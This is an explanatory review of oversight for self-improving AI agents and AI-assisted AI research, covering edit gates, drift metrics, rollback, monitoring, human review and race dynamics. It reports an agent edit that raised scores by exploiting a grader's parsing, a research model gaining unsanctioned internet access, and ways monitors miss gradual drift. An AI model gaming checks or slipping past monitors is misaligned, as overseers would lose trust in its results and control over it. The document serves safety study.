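*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own source code within limits its owner chooses. The strictest setting blocks all edits to that code. The next allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and the loosest allows edits to those files after a review. One copy, called Hope, ran for 161 days from February 2026 and dealt with about 3,600 people. Members of the public could suggest changes, but their messages couldn't directly make the agent save new code or restart. Its spending limit was kept outside the agent, where its ordinary tools couldn't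 raise it.

Such limits restrict where a system makes a change, but not how far the effects reach. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team divides an agent's scaffold into components that may act only at fixed points, such as just before the agent calls a tool. A program can then check that a new component accepts and returns the right kind of data, but a component that passes this check can still make the agent behave badly.

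A list can also omit something important. Ouroboros can choose which company's model it runs on. Switching models may require changing only one setting, but it can change what the agent refuses to do and multiply its costs without any difference visible to users. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat the choice of model as a change that needs auditing.

### Tests before a change is kept

A gate that checks only whether a change fixes its target problem will accept changes that damage other behavior. To test a new rule, Tayebati and colleagues' gate reruns up to three earlier failures and two sessions with protected results (things the agent had done well). The rule must raise the target score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, on at least one failure, and no measured score may fall by 0.05 or more. In 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 rules after such reruns, including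 211 that improved the result on the failure they were written for but damaged something that had worked before.

Some of that damage was probably due to chance, since agents' results vary between attempts and the gate evaluated each rule using at most five sessions. Agents with the gate completed more tasks than ordinary agents in all 16 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only two. The ordinary agents did not modify themselves, so these comparisons can't show how much worse the agents would have done if they had kept every rule.

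A system that tries many edits on the same few tasks will also keep some that scored higher only by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured this with small models that revised their own instructions when no real improvement was available. A gate that kept any edit with a higher score on 40 problems accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. Between 72% and 100% of them brought no improvement on fresh problems, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

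The proposed remedy treats each decision as a series of bets. A number *E* starts at 1 and changes only on problems that exactly one version gets right, with that version winning the bet. *E* is multiplied by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when the old one does, and the gate accepts the edit once *E* reaches 20. The new version needs eight wins if it never loses (1.5⁸ is about 25.6), or ten wins in total if it loses once. If it is no better than the old one, the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most one in twenty.

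This gate accepted almost nothing when no improvement was available. When a moderate improvement of about 18 points was available, it gained 14 of them, while the simpler gate gained all 18 but also accepted some harmful edits. The one-in-twenty limit on false acceptances applies to each edit separately, so a hundred useless proposals could still produce about five. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by giving each successive edit a smaller share of one error allowance for the entire run, and by keeping the old version when in doubt.

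### How small losses add up

The gate in HarnessX rejects an edit if any previously solved task now fails, but a task counts as solved if the agent succeeds in either of two attempts. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass 99% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time will still pass 84% of the time. An edit can therefore make the agent much less reliable at a task without being rejected.

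This happened on a benchmark of telecom customer service, where the system added another reminder to the agent's instructions or control code in each of five rounds. Compliance rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. A sixth reminder cut it to 80.7%. All six reminders passed the gate, though the system later diagnosed the problem and replaced the conflicting ones. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, an agent running on GPT-5.4 scored at most 73.8% under the same kind of gate and had fallen to 49.5% after 15 rounds.

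The Darwin Agent Team got better results with the same model by keeping several versions of the scaffold and sending each task to the version that did best on similar ones. Accuracy reached 87.4% and didn't fall back. The team measured these results on the same tasks it used to choose the edits, so the gain may be smaller on other tasks.

Small losses can add up even when a gate checks every edit. Suppose each edit lowers a safety property, such as the share of harmful requests an agent refuses, by 1% of its current level, and the gate detects only losses above 2%. If the gate compares each version with the one before, it measures a 1% loss every time and passes every edit. After 20 edits, about 82% of the original level (0.99²⁰) remains. If the gate instead compares each version with the original, it measures losses of 1%, 1.99% and then 2.97%, and stops the third edit.

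Comparing the agent with its original version also makes the loss easier to measure. If the agent refused 90% of harmful requests at first, one edit lowers that rate by 0.9 percentage points. Measuring a difference that small with a standard error of half a point takes about 7,000 requests for each version. After 20 edits the loss is about 16 points, which 200 requests would be enough to show clearly.

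The third edit in this example is no worse than the first two, but they had already used up the allowance. A person then has to decide whether the third edit is worth more than the first two, or whether to repair one of them to make room. The original version is also not always the right standard. In the telecom case, compliance after five reminders was still above its starting level, so a comparison with the original would not have revealed a problem before the sixth. A comparison with the best version so far would have shown a fall of 5.3 points. But the best of many scores is often partly due to luck, so a gate that uses it will sometimes reject harmless edits.

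### An index of drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure drift from the starting point with a single number. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's latest answer with its first answer to the same task:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.29 × distributional + 0.21 × structural + 0.12 × lexical.

The semantic part measures change in meaning by comparing numerical representations of the two answers. The distributional part measures how far recent answers have moved as a group, the structural part covers length and layout, and the lexical part covers word choice. Sahoo and colleagues set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using a small set of answers that people had labelled as drifted or not. The process stops if the index passes the threshold, an answer satisfies none of its constraints, earlier gains seem likely to be lost, or improvement levels off. It runs for at most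 20 cycles.

They tried this on a model with 8 billion weights and 63 tasks of each kind:

| Tasks | Quality at the start | Quality at the end | Mean drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Quality rose and the average index stayed below the threshold. Sahoo and colleagues expect that an unmonitored system would have done worse, but they never ran the system without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show that the safeguards prevented any drift. They calibrated the index on 18 tasks. They also report that 173 of the 189 main tasks (91.5%) levelled off, though they wrongly give this as 27.5% in one place. Each cycle prompted the model to improve on its previous answer, so the results provide little evidence about lasting changes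 to weights or code.

More basically, the index measures how much a reply changes, not how harmful the change is. Suppose the service agent's reply changes from "we never refund without a receipt" to "we always refund without a receipt". The four parts, in the order of the formula, might be 0.05, 0.03, 0 and 0.03, for an index of 0.03. A longer and more helpful reply with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 1 and 0.5 would have an index of 0.46, which would stop the process. The truthfulness results also suggest this weakness, since 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications and the average index for truthfulness was still well under the threshold. An index like this works better as a way to choose which answers a person should look at than as the only test of whether a system is safe.

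### When the gate is too strict

Gates can also reject good changes. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, had a language model propose 288 edits to the scaffold of an agent that solves data-science problems. The target for each edit was to raise the overall success rate by at least 5 points through tasks the agent had been failing, without changing the results on solved tasks too much. The gate tested each edit on 48 tasks and accepted it only if the result held after allowing for statistical error. A separate audit ran each version three times on 56 other tasks. In the audit, 95 edits appeared to meet the target, but the gate had accepted only 2.

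The 93 edits may not all have been useful. The audit figures did not account for chance, and the target let results on solved tasks change by up to 50 points on average, so an edit could meet it and still make the agent worse overall. The strongest evidence that the gate rejected a useful edit comes from a single case, in which further analysis showed that the edit raised overall success on the audit tasks by at least 5.6 points. The gate had estimated the edit's gain on failed tasks at 14.6 points, but rejected it because the lower end of the margin of error was 3.8, below the required 5.

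Cai and colleagues also prove that improvements take more test runs to confirm as an agent gets better. If the agent's average score falls short of perfect by *u*, the number of runs needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/*u*. Raising the score from 90% to 99% multiplies that minimum by ten.

A good gate may keep very few edits. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that proposed edits to itself overnight and kept one on one of four reported nights. Five tests clearly favoured that edit and none went against it, while on the other nights no test clearly favoured any edit. How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Rejecting a useful shortcut wastes some time, but accepting a harmful one may affect every later version, so it makes sense to demand more evidence of safety than of speed.

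### An evaluator the system can't edit

A test offers little protection if the system can rewrite it. In Tayebati and colleagues' design, the agent writes rules, but its tools can't reach the evaluator, the gate, the saved test cases or the record of decisions. To detect edits made during a review, Ouroboros computes a digital fingerprint of the proposed code before and after the review, and cancels the change if the two differ.

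A system can still exploit an evaluator that it can't edit. In a separate GAIA run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, one HarnessX edit in the tenth round added a tool and raised accuracy from 74.8% to 79.6%. The tool properly solved most of the newly passed tasks, but some passed only because their answers exploited regular patterns in how the checking program read them. This wasn't visible in the score, but analysis of the agent's logs revealed it a round later, and the next edit restricted the tool. Those logs also have to come from somewhere the agent can't alter, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's tool-use experiment showed.

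A separate judge may miss the same faults as the model it evaluates if the two were trained on similar data. Tayebati and colleagues score only the agent's task performance, so their gate would accept a rule that made the agent more efficient but less honest, unless the operator added a test for honesty. When the evaluator needs to change, Gong and colleagues would leave the decision to an authority that the proposed change can't modify or replace.

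### Approval by a person

A human reviewer can consider things that no test covers, but needs information about each change to judge it. Each HarnessX edit comes with a statement of what it alters, what it should achieve, and which tasks it should help or harm, so a reviewer can later compare these predictions with the results. On one benchmark of household tasks, the share of predicted changes that came true fell from 80% in the third round to zero in the seventh, which would give a reviewer good reason to trust the next statement less.

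Gong and colleagues would reserve the strongest checks for changes to shared components, evaluators and the improvement procedure, because these changes affect the largest number of later versions. HarnessX can require a person's approval for any edit above a risk level that the operator sets. The HarnessX experiments ran automatically without this step, so they don't show whether a person would have stopped the sixth reminder. Cai and colleagues describe another system, MOSS, which needs its user's approval before a new version goes into service.

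Language models, rather than people, reviewed 1,522 of Hope's attempts to edit itself. They recently blocked 63.5% of the edits they saw, but this high rate doesn't show whether they blocked the right ones. Checking that would require testing a sample of both the blocked and the accepted edits.

### Records of descent and rollback

Gong and colleagues propose linking every accepted change to its source, the evidence for it, whoever verified it, any new permissions, and everything later built on it. If the shop finds a bad refund note, the record shows which rules the agent derived from it and which other agents copied those rules. An investigator can report how many derived rules and copies the fault reached and how long it went unnoticed. Any that nobody has tested need their own category, or they may be mistaken for sound ones.

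A record of descent shows how a fault could have spread, but doesn't prove that it did. The record is also incomplete if an agent can copy material without logging it. For systems in which several agents work together, Chen, Feng and colleagues propose recording which agents called which others, as well as the source of each piece of text. The calls matter because giving a task to the wrong agent can lead to an unsafe action, even if that agent never read anything harmful.

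Rollback depends on these records. Ouroboros keeps its earlier versions and can restore one that has passed review. Its emergency stop goes to a separate supervising program, which ends all the agent's processes before the agent can respond. Razzhigaev and colleagues recorded no case of the agent resisting a shutdown, but they followed only one line of development for about five months. MOSS can return to the old version if the new one fails a health check. The check will catch a version that crashes, but probably not one that has become too generous with refunds.

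Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo the effects the system has already had. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid whose controller has learned an unsafe policy. Going back to the old policy can't by itself stop a cascade of failures that has already begun.

The hardest part of rollback is repairing everything derived from a fault. Chen, Feng and colleagues found that researchers have rarely tested this kind of repair. Most of the work they surveyed deals with what enters an agent's memory, what the agent retrieves and how to contain the immediate damage. The option of rollback is therefore not a good reason to loosen the earlier safeguards.

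### Can people do the reviewing?

People are too slow to review every change in some self-improving systems, but not in all of them. SEAL wrote 250 self-edits in a single round of training, while Hope averaged between nine and ten attempts a day, for a total of 1,522. At 20 minutes each, one person could have read all of Hope's attempts in about three hours a day. If people had read only the attempts that the AI reviewers passed, and the recent block rate had applied throughout, they would have seen three or four a day.

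When there are too many changes to read, people can review a random sample. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. If a reviewer reads one change in ten, the chance of missing every bad change is about 0.5% when there are 50 of them and 59% when there are five. Unless the system waits for the review before keeping a change, reviewers also find faults only after the system has kept them.

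Another answer is to sort changes by risk, so that a corrected spelling goes through automatically and a new refund rule waits for a person. But somebody has to judge the risk in advance, and each telecom reminder would probably have looked minor. A sensible rule would also count similar changes and send the fourth or fifth to a person, whatever its apparent risk.

Developers can also slow the cycle down. The shop might let its agent draft notes all day but add the approved ones only overnight, after testing them together. The agent would learn more slowly, which matters little for refund policy but more for a system that has to respond to a new kind of attack. Companies can do the same on a larger scale by pausing training runs.

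A more worrying objection is that people approve by habit. After a hundred harmless changes, a reviewer may barely look at the next one. None of the experiments described here measured how many bad changes human reviewers catch, or whether they catch fewer over time. Operators could measure this by occasionally including a change with a known fault and counting how often reviewers notice it. Until someone does this, human approval is a reasonable precaution, but its effectiveness is unknown.

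Replacing people with AI reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this, because an AI reviewer can make much the same mistake as people who trust a good track record. Before the sixth telecom reminder, HarnessX's AI critic flagged that "All 5 prior ships occupy the same bucket", meaning that the system kept making the same kind of edit. The critic approved the new edit anyway, because the earlier predictions had mostly come true and no regressions were on record.

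AI seems more useful for preparing evidence. One round on GAIA produced about 10 million tokens of logs, too many for a person to read. One stage of HarnessX condensed them to about 10,000 tokens, which a person could read in under an hour. But the reviewer then depends on what the summary includes. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that AI reviewers can share the agent's blind spots, so a person should also read some of the original logs, chosen at random.

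The objection that people can't read weight changes is correct, and none of these replies removes it. Tayebati and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the weights fixed and letting the agent change only written rules. Developers who want to update weights can put every update in the highest risk tier, make updates less often and test each one for longer. But the reviewer is then approving test results, as with SEAL's self-edits, and can't judge harms that the tests don't cover. Readable changes have a milder form of the same problem. Anyone can read the setting that switches Ouroboros to a different model, but it doesn't show what the new model will refuse to do.

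## Oversight when AI helps to build its successors

A gate can check one change to one running system. AI companies also run a slower and larger cycle, in which the current model writes code and runs experiments for training the next one. This cycle can be recursive even if no system rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people, agents, automatic tests and data centres can form the loop together.

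### From one model to the next

Companies differ in the details, but one generation goes roughly as follows:

1. Researchers decide what the next model should do better and which ideas to try.
2. Agents running on the current model write code for these ideas and test them on small models.
3. Researchers interpret the results and choose which ideas go into the full training run.
4. The company trains the new model and tests it.
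5. Employees start using the new model in their own work, often before its public release, and its agents do the coding and testing for the generation after it.

In the notation for self-improving systems, the update function *f* is now a whole company, and *A′* is a separate model instead of an edited version of *A*. This makes some parts of control easier. Months can pass between generations, so people have more time to test a new model than a new note in an agent's memory. The company can also keep the old weights and go back to the previous model. But the new model may already have written training code, tests and monitoring tools that the company still uses after withdrawing it. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood.

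### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

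Claude is strongest at experiments with a fixed target. In a test that Anthropic repeats for every new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result doesn't mean real training runs became 52 times faster.

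Judgement about what to try next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had them suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from five months earlier. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, Claude rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

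In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an estimate of how much research Claude leads. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

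Anthropic described its method in some detail, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, summarises it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels. Claude then investigated how employees did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI had done. The 26% is therefore a model's assessment of its own contribution, and the share of tasks may differ from the share of progress. Still, the change since February is too large for small rating errors to explain.

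In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. That year it also gave its first "High" rating for self-improvement. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reached that level if it helped every researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would.

### Is progress getting faster?

AI could do much of the work of building its successors without making progress much faster, for instance if researchers still had to wait for computing power. The best outside evidence on this comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building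 AI* (Lorica, 2026).

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

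METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, measured against the earlier pace of research. Anthropic used a different baseline in its August risk report, which said, according to Benzinga (2026), that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The two statements are compatible if the pace has doubled. If it rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, so research is moving about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 2.1, which would contradict Anthropic's statement.

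Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning in full, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Progress has also sped up this much before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies started to rely more on reinforcement learning and to build models that reason at length before answering. A new training method can thus nearly double the rate of progress without AI doing much of the research.

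Computing power is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the compute used for experiments matters too. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, progress is only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast when their compute stays the same, but four times as fast when their compute also quadruples. A company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for them. When Tadepalli counts that compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. He concludes that limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow the cycle.

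The model also helps to interpret a poll from March, in which the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that AI would be as useful to the company as having every employee work four times as fast on everything, including meetings and thinking, and calls that very unlikely. Anthropic also expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

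None of this shows that the cycle is self-reinforcing, which would require each improved system to be better at making further improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested this on a small scale. An agent that had emerged from 50 rounds of self-improvement drove three new runs of 50 rounds, and the original, human-designed agent drove three others. The two did about equally well, with the original slightly ahead, but three runs each were too few to settle the question. According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, the speedup at Anthropic comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

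### AI as a safety researcher

AI that speeds up research on making models more capable might also speed up research on making them safe. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

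Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found a similar strength in AI agents at Anthropic. The agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and flattery. They reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

AI does much worse when nobody supplies the test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, so even the best model may have had little judgement. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the experiment on three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it, so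 better general ability had not brought better judgement about research.

For now, people can delegate the search for a fix once they have a good measure of the failure. They still need to decide which failures matter and whether the measure captures them. As agents produce more proposals, choosing among them will take more of the reviewers' time, and AI is a poor substitute for people at that step. People sometimes misjudge proposals too, so a company would benefit from having several reviewers for those that affect a whole generation of models.

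Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, doubts that people could ever hand over alignment research completely. Building the system that does all later alignment research would itself be alignment research, the last that people do, and they would have to get it right without knowing what would follow. He also doubts that human approval would mean much if people no longer understood what they were approving. Judges already tend to defer to simple software that labels a defendant "high-risk", and a far more capable system arguing that its successor was safe would be harder still to overrule.

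### Thresholds that are hard to measure

Companies have promised stronger safeguards once their models reach a certain level of research ability, but these promises depend on someone noticing when a model reaches it. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After the October assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

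Anthropic said in August that it was less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning models scored too high for the tests to register further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities of public models were also getting harder to measure. A company that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold will therefore probably act late. It could instead apply the stronger safeguards as soon as it can no longer show that the model is below the threshold.

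OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a simpler measure. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic and published its figures, but noted that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a model that is much better at AI research.

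### Monitoring, pauses and halt systems

Thresholds apply to whole models, not to the individual actions that agents take inside a company. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. As with Ouroboros's AI reviewers, the block rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous actions got through.

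Other monitors look at finished work. According to IT之家, they flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checking, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. Human review at this scale therefore depends almost entirely on the automatic ranking. If 100 of the flagged transcripts each week showed a serious problem and the ranking were no better than chance, people would see one of them about once every 20 weeks. Anthropic could test the ranking by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it placed lower.

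OpenAI has shown that a company can stop part of the cycle. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the containment (OpenAI, 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*). A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic's agents made about 370 decisions a second in August, and at that rate agents could make about 13,000 more decisions in those 35 seconds. The 35 seconds also start only after somebody has noticed the problem and given the order.

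OpenAI also requires a review before its staff can use a research model, and another before release. The review before staff use matters most when AI helps to build its successors, because employees' agents may start using the new model to write code for the next one as soon as employees have access. By the time of the release review, the model may already have influenced its successor.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposed some safeguards of this kind a year earlier. It recommended that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, even after automating the work, and that they be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

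### Where routine development ends

Rules for recursive self-improvement need a definition, but companies don't agree on one. Fortune reports that some use the term for any feedback from AI that improves a model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. The industry has been doing it for years by the broad definition, but a company using the narrow one could automate 95% of its research and still say that it had not begun.

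In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology asks how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations are more informative than a single percentage of work done by AI, because it matters which steps AI controls. A company where AI writes all the code but people choose the experiments and run the tests keeps more control than one where AI does half of everything, including the safety tests.

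Existing laws barely mention the cycle. A recital of the European Union's AI Act lists models "training other models" among possible risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which would cover research agents, but it doesn't name recursive self-improvement. Neither law limits how much AI research a company may automate. The Korean forum post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that in September 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessors have.

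### What will set the pace?

Mowshowitz thinks full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away and would probably go very badly. He relies on METR's estimate and its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration. He also cites Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

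That extrapolation is based on only a few months of data. It also treats all tasks as equally easy to automate, though companies probably automate the easiest ones first. But people who expected slower progress have recently been wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Those who expect slower change point to the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic discusses this under the name of Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

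1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job gets done about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the job would get done only 5 times faster, because the other 20% would take as long as before. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

The same formula shows that the incentive to drop human review will grow as AI speeds up the rest of the work. If half of the remaining 20% is human review, a company that skipped it before AI sped anything up would have worked about 11% faster. Once AI does the 80% ten times faster, skipping review raises the overall speedup from 3.6 to 5.6 times, a gain of 56%. A slow review process may therefore hold back the cycle for a while, but it isn't a dependable limit unless a rule or an agreement protects it.

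Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, questions whether there is a "self" that improves. In his view, every self-improvement loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, and someone has to create that signal and change it when it stops working. Recent gains came largely from training on tasks with answers that a program can check, so they don't necessarily extend to deciding what is worth studying. He also expects agents that share the same training to converge on similar ideas. As evidence, he cites a study in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could set up experiments but failed badly at the research, and didn't start over when an approach clearly wasn't working.

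This fits the *TASTE* results. The cycle could still continue, since people can supply the missing judgement while AI does the rest, and METR measured an acceleration under those conditions. Salvaggio's objection is more useful as a reminder of who is responsible. Companies set the goals, pay for the computing power and decide when to train, so regulators can address a company without waiting until a model counts as a self.

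Much of the disagreement about safeguards arises because people expect different outcomes. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI wouldn't take over the universe with space probes. He thinks members had different futures in mind. In the mildest, AI is much stronger than it is now but stays mostly in the digital world. In another, it controls factories and robots but still reasons in ways that people can follow. In the most extreme, people can no longer understand what it is doing well enough to give useful feedback. Better cybersecurity would help a great deal in the mildest future but hardly at all in the most extreme.

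### A game about whether to begin

Even a company that thinks the risk is too high may go ahead because it expects a rival to. Conitzer models this as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains 1. Each process that anyone starts causes an expected damage of *r* to both parties. One party's payoffs are then:

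| | The rival starts | The rival doesn't start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| Don't start | −*r* | 0 |

Starting adds 1 − *r* to a party's payoff whatever the rival does. If *r* is 1/4, both parties start and each ends up with 1/2, which is better for both than if neither had started. If *r* is 3/4, both still start, but each ends up with −1/2 and would have preferred that neither had, which makes this case a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is 3/2, starting hurts a party more than it helps, so neither starts.

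All this assumes that the risks add up. They might instead coincide, if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no further risk, and the payoff when both start would be 1 − *r*. Conitzer expects the truth to be somewhere in between. The middle column below shows a case in which the second process adds half as much damage as the first.

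| Damage, *r* | Risks add up | Second process adds half | Risks coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain | Both start and gain | Both start and gain |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose | Both start and lose | Both start and gain |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start or neither does | Either both start or neither does |

When *r* is 3/2 and the risks coincide, each party's best choice is to do what the other does. If the rival has already started, the danger exists anyway, and a party that holds back only gives up the benefit. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may do so because the other does. He finds it strange that anyone would end up in this situation, and suggests that people drift into it, as the neighbours did by getting used to small candles and companies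 did by getting used to building slightly better models.

Let *q* be the probability a party assigns to its rival starting. With coinciding risks, a party that starts gets 1 − *r* whether or not its rival does, while one that holds back expects −*qr*. Starting is therefore better when *q* is greater than 1 − 1/*r*. This threshold is 1/3 when *r* is 3/2, and 9/10 when *r* is 10. Moderate distrust can therefore lead two parties to an outcome they both want to avoid, but much less easily if they agree that the danger is very large.

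In the game, both parties face the same *r* and know it, whereas real companies disagree about the risk, and Conitzer argues that nobody understands it yet. A party that believes *r* is 1/4 will start no matter what its rival promises. Real companies also have no clear starting moment, because AI's share of the research rises gradually. Conitzer suggests that people could create one by defining a red line.

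A red line would also give the parties something to verify, which is the most direct way to lower *q*. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It adds that an agreement would have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Checking compliance would be hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer that secretly continued could take the lead.
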